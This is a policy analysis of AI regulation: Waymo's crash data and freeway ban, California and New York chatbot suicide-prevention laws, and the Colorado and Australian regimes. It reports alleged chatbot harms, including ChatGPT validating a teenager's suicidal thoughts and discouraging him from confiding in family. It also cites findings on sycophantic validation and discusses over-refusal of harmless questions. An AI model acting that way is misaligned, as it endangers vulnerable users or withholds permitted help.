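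The exact percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's crash rate was similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the reduction was 90% in one city and 65% in the other because the estimated human crash rates differed. Even so, the overall benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers on these streets.

Waymo conducted this study of its own product, although outsiders can check more of it than usual. Waymo publishes the identification numbers of the crashes it counted, so researchers can find them in NHTSA's public data, but they still depend on Waymo for the mileage. Quartz (2026) notes that the research includes work with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. Waymo and Swiss Re's joint study of 25 million miles used liability claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. This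 supports the main result with a different kind of data, but Waymo employees took part in that study too. There appears to be no fully independent replication of the 2026 analysis.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software. Its record over older miles may therefore be weak evidence about the current version. If a bad update had doubled the injury rate over the last 10 million miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.70. An average over hundreds of millions of miles is good evidence about the program as a whole, but it would be very slow to reveal a new fault.

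Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. Human driving in the US results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate only about three would be expected over Waymo's total mileage.

Despite these limits, the figures are much better evidence than hospitals or employers have produced about their AI systems. Crash reports are compulsory, and crashes can be counted per mile driven and compared with those of human drivers on similar streets. By contrast, the FDA's recall records don't include the number of patients, and New York's hiring audits don't show whether rejected applicants deserved the job.

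### Back off the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. The benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't show whether those rides were safe. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

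On November 11 the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and changed the company's permit to ban them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. It kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week, and said nobody had been hurt in the recent incidents.

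This was the second suspension of the year. Similar incidents had led to restrictions in May. Waymo made changes and gradually restored freeway rides from late July, but the changes evidently weren't enough. Waymo also recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. In November, Carscoops reported two Waymo recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

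The NTSB is also investigating a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo struck a student, who reported minor injuries.

The freeway ban shows that a permit lets a regulator act on a fault without waiting for crash statistics. The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, before anyone was injured, and limited the ban to the roads where the fault had appeared. By contrast, NHTSA began examining in April 2024 whether Tesla's warnings worked and has yet to publish an answer. But the DMV's first intervention failed to keep the cars out of construction zones. Before letting a service return, a regulator should probably run its own test of the fix, for example by setting up closed lanes on a test track and varying the cones, signs and lighting.

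### Permits, technology or company

The city figures don't directly support crediting California's permits with Waymo's low injury rate. Combining them gives a reduction of about 84% against the human benchmark in the two California areas and 77% in the other three. The difference comes from California's higher benchmark. Waymo's own crash rate was somewhat higher in California, at about 0.76 per million miles compared with 0.57 elsewhere.

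The permits may still be useful, because a comparison between states would miss any benefit that crosses state lines. Waymo uses much the same technology everywhere, so if a Californian requirement improves it, people in Phoenix and Austin also benefit. The nationwide freeway pause is a clear example of a company changing its service in one state because of a regulator in another.

Safety seems to depend heavily on the company. Uber and Waymo both tested in Arizona under few state requirements, and Cruise got the same California permits as Waymo. A permit system may still have helped by keeping less careful companies off the road or slowing them down. Uber refused to apply for a testing permit in California, so the state revoked its test cars' registrations, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona in December 2016. California's rule kept those cars off its own streets for a while, but the testing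 moved to Tempe.

Data from Waymo alone cannot separate the effects of its technology from those of its management. That would take comparable figures from several driverless-car companies, including some that operate under weak rules. NHTSA already collects these companies' crash reports, but it would also have to make them report how many miles their cars drive and on what kinds of road.

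## Required guardrails for chatbots after suicides and self-harm

After families sued over teenagers' deaths, California and New York began to require chatbot operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. In developers' own tests, newer models handle such conversations better than older ones, though they are less reliable in long conversations. No study appears to have measured whether the required guardrails prevent suicide or self-harm. Nobody tracks how many people are harmed after talking to a chatbot the way researchers track robotaxi crashes per mile driven.

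### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, that October. She alleged that the company had released the app to children without adequate safeguards and that a character had drawn her son into a sexualized relationship. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims.

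In May 2025 a federal judge rejected that defense and let the case continue under product liability law, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas a character expressed. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

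Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the family also claims OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

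OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court has decided which account is right. If OpenAI's figure is accurate, the referrals did not prevent his death, which is a reason for caution about laws that rely on them.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge put Raine and about a dozen similar cases under joint management (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The coordinated cases are still at an early stage and don't appear to have produced a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. More suits followed in October, including separate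 ones from eight state attorneys general, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes as coordinated and partly identical.

The lawsuits seem to have changed chatbots before any statute did. OpenAI outlined planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It then announced that parents could link their accounts to their children's and get an alert if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025. California's first chatbot law took effect in January 2026, after these announcements, so if harm fell that year, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the law.

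### California's SB 243, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it, so Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) expects it to include some general-purpose chatbots.

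The first duty requires the operator to make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. This probably does little to prevent emotional dependence, because research cited by the Assembly committee suggests that users often know they are talking to software and become attached anyway.

The operator's second duty is to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Without one, the operator may not let the chatbot engage with users of any age. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. The law doesn't specify what share of these users the system has to recognize, or how its other replies should change after the referral.

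The operator must also tell users it knows are minors that the chatbot is AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A company that never asks about age can avoid most of these duties, because they depend on its knowing that a user is a minor. The operator must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

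A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. If a chatbot displayed a hotline number every time but otherwise encouraged the user's despair, the family might struggle to win under SB 243, depending on how a court read the duty to maintain a protocol. They could still sue for negligence, because the law leaves every other legal duty in place. Some Illinois bills on catastrophic harm would instead shield companies that comply from liability.

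James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry lobbying, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. That is a fair description of the law's protections for minors. An earlier draft would also have required regular outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But Steyer's description understates the importance of the right to sue, which New York's law lacks.

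### Adam's Law

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that he feared could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. On September 10, 2026, he signed a less strict compromise that was named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Adam's Law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires an operator to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, which removes the incentive not to ask about age. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot for children, the operator must assess the risks to them and take reasonable measures against those it finds. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation into the next. Only a parent can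 change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, for example, expressing romantic interest in a child or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a safety concern.

If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988. Either response satisfies the law at that point, although Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep relevant records for at least three years.

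The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. For those six months, California will apparently have no rule requiring chatbots to remind children to take a break.

The new law protects adults much less than minors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of those who died in five of the wrongful-death claims against OpenAI as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five would have been too old for the law's protections for minors, unless the operator had chosen to apply them to everyone.

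### New York and Congress

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. These duties apply to users of all ages, so operators don't need to check ages. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The Assembly committee reports that in 2026 New York also passed a stricter bill for minors, S 9051, which builds on the bill Newsom vetoed.

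The GUARD Act, the best-known federal bill, would go further than either state. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. The original version would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification for chatbots, and fine companies up to $100,000 if their chatbots encourage minors to kill themselves. When Adam's Law passed the California legislature at the end of August 2026, one of its authors said in *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, that the state was still "filling the regulatory void" left by the federal government.

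### Short tests

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a useful test has to ask each question many times. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians sorted them by risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, which produced 9,000 responses.

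None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians rated as very high risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones, such as requests for statistics. The chatbots were much less consistent on questions between these extremes. One step below the highest risk, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was more cautious, but it also often declined to answer harmless factual questions. A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, but the results suggest these guardrails worked well only when the risk was obvious.

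For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ChatGPT 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 20 times each, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. This rate depends on the prompts the group chose and how it defined harm, so it isn't an estimate of how often teenagers get harmful answers.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. ChatGPT would not have made all of them suicidal, since about 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year.

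OpenAI then updated its model with help from more than 170 clinicians. In OpenAI's own test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that failed to meet its standards fell from 23% to 9%. This is a large improvement on that test, but the company chose difficult cases on purpose, so the 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people. OpenAI also wrote the standards, and the clinicians who reviewed responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

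### Why long conversations are harder

The Raine complaint describes months of conversation rather than a single question. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (Anthropic, 2025) reports how often three Anthropic models responded appropriately to single questions and in longer conversations. The last column shows a harder test, in which each model had to continue a real conversation that an older model had begun.

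| Model | Single message with clear risk | Conversation of several turns | Taking over an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 70% |

All three models look nearly perfect on single messages, but the oldest failed almost half of the longer conversations. A regulator who saw only the single-message results would have had little reason to prefer the newest model to the oldest. The company built these tests, graded its own models and has since replaced all three, but the gap between the single-message and longer-conversation results is still good evidence against relying on short tests.

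OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. One cause is that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, and tends to stay consistent with them. If those replies affirmed a user's view that life is hopeless, the next one is likely to do the same.

Training adds to the problem by rewarding replies that people like. The Assembly committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI answers validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people's answers did. Warning signs may also be spread across a conversation. A user might mention a job loss, then ask a seemingly neutral question an hour later, and neither message would raise concern by itself.

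Even if a guardrail didn't weaken, it would be more likely to fail at least once in a longer conversation. If each reply to a suicidal user has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply after *n* replies is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 10% after 10 replies and 87% after 200. So a pass rate of 99% per reply would be much less reassuring for someone who talks to the chatbot every night.

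Adam's Law addresses the weakening of safety measures in long conversations more directly than SB 243 does. By default, chatbots can't draw on a child's earlier conversations. Operators that want to offer 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default need controls against this weakening, such as limits on long exchanges. The one-hour limit should also help by preventing longer exchanges. But the law makes no express exception for a child who reaches the limit in the middle of a crisis. Operators should at least connect that child to a person before ending the session.

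### What happens to users

None of these tests measured whether people were safer afterward, and the few trials that have followed users measured other outcomes. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for therapy, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among participants with depression who used it. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so the trial provides little evidence about ordinary chatbots with an automatic referral.

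Another trial, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. This gives weak support for limiting children's time with chatbots. The participants were adults, and the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

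Death statistics are unlikely to show the effect of a state law, even if it saves lives. Suppose 100 minors in a state die by suicide each year, chatbots contribute to four of the deaths, and the law prevents two of those four. The expected total would fall from 100 to 98, but chance alone would often move it by 10 in either direction, so the effect would be undetectable in the annual totals.

Researchers could learn more by measuring a guardrail's direct effects. An operator could randomly show users in distress either a hotline number or a button that calls the hotline, then compare how many reach a counselor and, with consent, how they feel a week later. Both groups would have a way to get help. Adam's Law lets operators use such a button for children in imminent danger, so it would be useful to know whether children press it.

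### False alarms, refusals and age checks

Guardrails also affect people who are in no danger. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show explicit signs of suicidal intent. If the system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones, so about 88% of its alerts are wrong.

That is acceptable if an alert only displays a hotline number, which a teenager can ignore, but it is more serious if the alert goes to a parent. Teenagers who expect this may stop telling the chatbot anything, and a few teenagers could be in danger from the parent. Adam's Law requires the operator to tell the child about the notice and to withhold it if it risks serious harm to them, but the operator may know very little about the family.

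A cautious company might also make its chatbot refuse to discuss distress at all. In a 2025 survey, McBain and colleagues found that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice, and 93% of those users found the advice helpful. Users can't always judge whether advice is good, but some of them may have nobody else to ask. Companies can avoid over-refusal, however. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects.

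Adam's Law could still push companies toward refusal, because it requires them to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, or from trying to diagnose or treat children. The ban on treatment exempts only chatbots that are built for that purpose and that the FDA regulates as medical devices. The FDA had apparently authorized no generative AI devices as of June, so the exemption probably covers no chatbots yet. The law does let chatbots give children information about abuse, neglect and other unsafe situations.

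Age checks affect adults too. According to Eichen and Leong, an app can usually rely on the user's phone or computer to report only an age bracket. In a web browser, an operator may need another method. California's proposed rules allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic checks that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not users' own statements of their age. A person who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts anonymously may be unwilling to upload an identity card first. The cryptographic checks would mostly avoid this problem if they work well. An operator can also skip age checks by treating everyone as a child, but adults would then face the one-hour limit.

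### Free speech

Courts could still strike down some of these rules under the First Amendment. The Assembly committee's staff argue that the state can restrict the output of an AI system operating on its own. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, that constitutional protection may weaken as technology makes a machine's output less closely tied to a person's choices. The ruling in Garcia also favors the states.

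But Barrett was writing only for herself, and the majority in that case held that the Constitution generally protects platforms' editorial choices about what to show. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the committee also cites, thinks that AI has no speech rights but that restricting its speech can violate the rights of people, possibly including its users. The duty to show a crisis number is probably the easiest to defend, because it adds a short factual message and removes nothing. The rule against "excessive praise or flattery" in Adam's Law looks harder to defend, because a company can't easily tell excessive praise from ordinary encouragement.

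### What the reports could reveal

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report, and the office must publish data from it. The report must describe the operator's protocols, but the only number it must include is how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous year. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't let them include the results in the report. An earlier draft would have required data on how often users or chatbots raised suicidal thoughts.

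A count of referrals is almost impossible to interpret. If one operator reports 10,000 referrals and another reports 1,000, the first may have more users in distress, a better detector, or a chatbot that repeats the same referral more often. One person who received 100 referrals, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did, would count the same as 100 people who each received one.

The report would be far more useful if it included the number of users, how many different people received a referral and how many of them contacted the service. Operators could also have clinicians review a random sample of conversations, including ones the system didn't flag, and report missed cases and false alarms by conversation length. Operators wouldn't have to publish anyone's messages, though reviewers would have to read some very private ones under strict rules.

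Adam's Law may produce some of this information. Its audits must describe how operators test whether their precautions work. The first audits are not due until 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave out small companion apps with weak safeguards. The full audits will stay confidential, and the public will get only a high-level summary. A June version of the bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data and required the attorney general to report on the audits each year, but the legislature removed both provisions before passing it.

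## Colorado and Australia: two broad regimes dropped before they applied

California aimed its chatbot laws at one kind of product after particular deaths. Colorado and Australia planned much broader rules that would have applied one set of precautions to AI in lending, hiring, health care and other areas where a mistake can do serious harm. Colorado passed its law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 without enforcing it. Australia proposed ten mandatory guardrails in 2024 and dropped them 15 months later. Neither regime took effect, so neither produced any data on harm. Colorado's new law relies mainly on human review after a bad decision, which is often a poor substitute for testing the system beforehand.

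### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to Byte Back (2026). A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to give them a job, a loan or a home. The duty was to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age.

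The law also specified much of what reasonable care involved. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) lists risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews among the duties. A deployer generally had to assess each system's risk of discrimination at least once a year and record how it was addressing that risk. If the attorney general sued a deployer that had met the law's requirements, the court would apply a rebuttable presumption that the deployer had used reasonable care.

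Colorado had therefore combined a condition of deployment with a narrow liability shield. The presumption applied only when the attorney general enforced this law, so it did not help a company sued by a rejected applicant under ordinary discrimination law.

### Two years of delay and a lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, while expressing "reservations", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). He wanted lawmakers to simplify it, but attempts to amend its substance failed in 2025. StateScoop reports that at a special session that August, the legislature only delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

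In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) describes six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. xAI argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's views. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side.

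On April 27, with both sides' agreement, the court paused enforcement of SB 24-205 and any law that replaced it in the same legislative session. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), bars Attorney General Phil Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

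Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The new act doesn't expressly cancel the old law's start date of June 30, 2026, so the old duties may have legally applied for six months. This made little practical difference, because only the attorney general, Weiser, could enforce them and he said he would not, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

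The lawsuit, *xAI v. Weiser*, was still open on June 1 (Gibson, 2026), and no ruling on an injunction appears to have followed. Some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot, because the new law removes many of the provisions xAI challenged. If the case continues without a ruling, the April order could delay enforcement of the new law too. Law firms describe the order's scope differently. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* mentions a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, while Davis Wright Tremaine quotes wording that isn't limited to one company.

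### What Colorado removed and kept

SB 26-189 covers software whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The law no longer uses the term "high-risk". The new law's terms in the table come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Requirement | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
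| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Risk management program | Yes | Removed |
| Impact assessment | At least yearly | Removed |
| Reports to the attorney general | Yes | Removed |
| Notice that the company uses the software | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
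| Effect of compliance in court | Presumption of reasonable care | No defense |

The change in the wording on human review makes it easier for companies to argue against providing it. Few could have called review technically infeasible, because a company can nearly always find a person to look at a file. "Commercially reasonable", which the act doesn't define, lets them argue that review costs too much.

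EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements, exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software and gives individuals no right to sue under it. The complaint about exemptions is only partly fair, because insurers, for example, remain subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms, and the FDA regulates makers of medical devices. But hospitals and other health-care organizations covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the act except when they hire people, and privacy law doesn't require them to test whether software treats patients fairly.

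Some of the new provisions favor injured people. A company can't use its compliance as a defense to a discrimination suit, and developers and deployers can't use a contract to pass on the cost of their own discrimination. But enforcement looks limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time job. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

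### One rejected loan application

An invented case shows how the change could affect one person. An online lender refuses applicants whom its software scores below 600, and a nurse scores 580. Her file wrongly includes a debt she has repaid, which lowers her score by 10 points. The software also deducts 25 points because of her neighborhood, where most residents are Hispanic, although people there repay their loans as reliably as anyone else. Without these two faults, she would score 615.

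Under the 2024 law, the lender should have checked for differences between groups in its yearly assessment. If it had found the neighborhood deduction, reasonable care would probably have required removing it. The nurse would then have scored 605 and received the loan, even with the wrong debt on her file. If the lender had missed the deduction, she could still have asked it to correct the debt and appealed to a person.

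Under the 2026 law, the lender can use the software without assessing it for discrimination. It must post a notice that it uses the software and, within 30 days of the refusal, explain the software's role and the nurse's rights. Federal law already requires lenders to notify people they turn down, and Colorado lets them use a single notice if it meets the requirements of both laws.

The nurse finds the repaid debt and has it corrected, which raises her score to 590, still 10 points short. The right to correct errors doesn't cover scores or predictions, so it doesn't help her with the neighborhood deduction.

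Her best hope is human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to override the decision, and must consider the primary evidence rather than default to the software's output. They must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. A careful reviewer might see the neighborhood deduction, or notice that she has a steady salary, and approve the loan. But the reviewer sees only one nurse who just missed the cutoff, not the hundreds of her neighbors who lost the same 25 points. The lender might also say that a review isn't commercially reasonable for a small loan.

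The nurse could sue for discrimination under either version of the law. Under the 2024 law, her lawyer could have asked for the lender's assessments, but under the 2026 law the lender may not have any.

### The fight over the new rules

Colorado Attorney General Weiser has to write detailed rules before the law applies. His office published a first draft in August 2026 and took comments until October 26, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

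The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and when companies' duties begin (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Attorney General Weiser has said only that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and a later attorney general could ignore that. The complaint is reasonable because companies had only a revised draft less than ten weeks before the law was due to apply.

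The Chamber also objects to a presumption in the revised draft. If a decision-maker looked at the software's output about a person and the decision matched it, the state would presume that the output had materially influenced the decision. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation, and arithmetic supports the point. If a loan officer and a program each independently reject 30% of applicants, they will agree in 58% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

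But only the lender knows how its loan officers use the score, so without a presumption the attorney general might never be able to prove that it influenced a decision. New York City let employers judge whether its audit law covered their tools, and few published audits. A company can also rebut Colorado's presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. That seems a fair compromise, provided the company has to produce records from the time of the decision rather than rely on the officer's later assurances.

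Crenshaw argues that the act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override, so the draft's human review requirements go beyond it. This description omits half of the act's definition, including the duties most likely to protect the nurse, which are to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software.

Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. In October comments, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could still use some of them to avoid responsibility.

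### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's proposal of September 2024 was closer to the EU's AI Act. It would have required companies that develop or use high-risk AI to:

1. set up and publish a process for accountability
2. manage risks
3. protect their systems and control the quality of their data
4. test systems before release and monitor them afterward
5. make sure that people can control a system or step in
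6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or its decisions
7. give affected people a way to challenge its use or results
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify that they comply with the other guardrails.

The rejected nurse would have benefited from both testing before the decision and a way to contest it afterward. The government had still not settled what counted as high-risk, and asked whether to list particular uses, as the EU does, or set out principles about the severity and extent of possible harm. A list is easier to follow but goes out of date when new uses appear. Principles can cover those uses but leave companies unsure which ones are covered. The government also proposed to cover the most capable general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

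Under the Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), published on December 2, existing laws will instead "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator will handle AI in its own field. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* reports that the government will neither make the guardrails mandatory nor pass a separate AI act. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, describes work on the guardrails as paused, which leaves more room for the government to resume it.

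In the plan's chapters on reducing harm and promoting responsible practices, the government gives reasons for its new approach but doesn't mention the ten guardrails or explain why it rejected them. It argues that most Australian law is technology-neutral and already applies to AI, that existing regulators have the expertise, and that targeted laws can respond quickly to new risks. It cites a Treasury review which found that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as buyers of other goods. It also says that uncertainty about liability slows companies' use of AI, and promises to clarify how existing laws apply.

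A new AI Safety Institute will monitor and test AI and advise regulators, but Australia's national AI plan does not describe any power for it to make a company test a product or keep one off the market. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, put the institute's budget at A$30 million and call the decision on guardrails a "major reversal".

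Relying on existing regulators is most convincing where one of them already controls what companies may sell. Australia's medical regulator oversees AI in medical devices and has reviewed whether its rules need strengthening. The approach is less convincing for hiring software. A rejected applicant may have a good claim under discrimination law but no way to find out how the software treated other people. The government says it is considering reforms on algorithmic bias, which suggests it doesn't think existing law is enough there.

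### Costs, definitions and political support

Critics attacked Colorado's 2024 law largely for its expected cost, but no company ever had to comply with it, so any cost figures would have been predictions. Crenshaw says the state has published no quantitative analysis of what companies would pay even under the narrower replacement. Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* says that Australia's choice reduces the burden on companies. That may well be true, but a lower burden is a good result only if the abandoned precautions would have prevented less harm than they cost.

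Neither government found an easy way to define which systems need special care. Colorado dropped the term "high-risk" but now relies on "materially influences" to identify those systems, and companies and regulators are already arguing about that phrase. Companies have to document harmless tools if the definition is broad, but can avoid the law if it is narrow, as they could in New York.

Broad laws may also be politically fragile, especially when they start long after lawmakers pass them. Colorado's opponents had two years to campaign before the law could help anyone. But Polis's doubts, the lawsuit and federal pressure all worked against the law too, so it is hard to say which mattered most. In July 2026, Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal still singled out the Colorado law after its repeal. Two abandoned regimes can't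 establish that broad laws always fail, since the EU has postponed its high-risk duties but not repealed them.

Narrower rules had more success in Colorado. In the month that the legislature replaced its general AI law, it also passed a chatbot law that requires operators to have protocols for suicide and self-harm. Unlike California's first chatbot law, Colorado's lets the attorney general demand yearly figures on how well the safeguards work.

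### Review afterward or testing beforehand

Human review on request works best for mistakes specific to one person. No test of the lender's software would have revealed that the nurse had repaid her debt, but she knew it and could prove it.

Review is much weaker against a fault that affects a whole group. It corrects a share *q* × *k* of wrong rejections, where *q* is the share of wrongly rejected people who ask for a review and *k* is the share of their cases that the reviewer corrects. Suppose the neighborhood deduction causes 400 people to be wrongly refused a loan each year. If 10% of them ask for a review and reviewers correct 60% of those cases, 24 of the 400 get their loans. A test before launch would prevent as many wrong rejections on average if it had a 6% chance of getting the deduction removed. If the test had a 50% chance, about 83% of the people affected would have to ask for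 a review to get the same result.

The 2024 law might not have achieved even 6%. Companies would have assessed their own systems, and a company could have written a long assessment without looking closely at its results. Some New York employers similarly published audits based on random test data. The calculation supports a test that can find faults and leads to changes, and an impact assessment may not be such a test.

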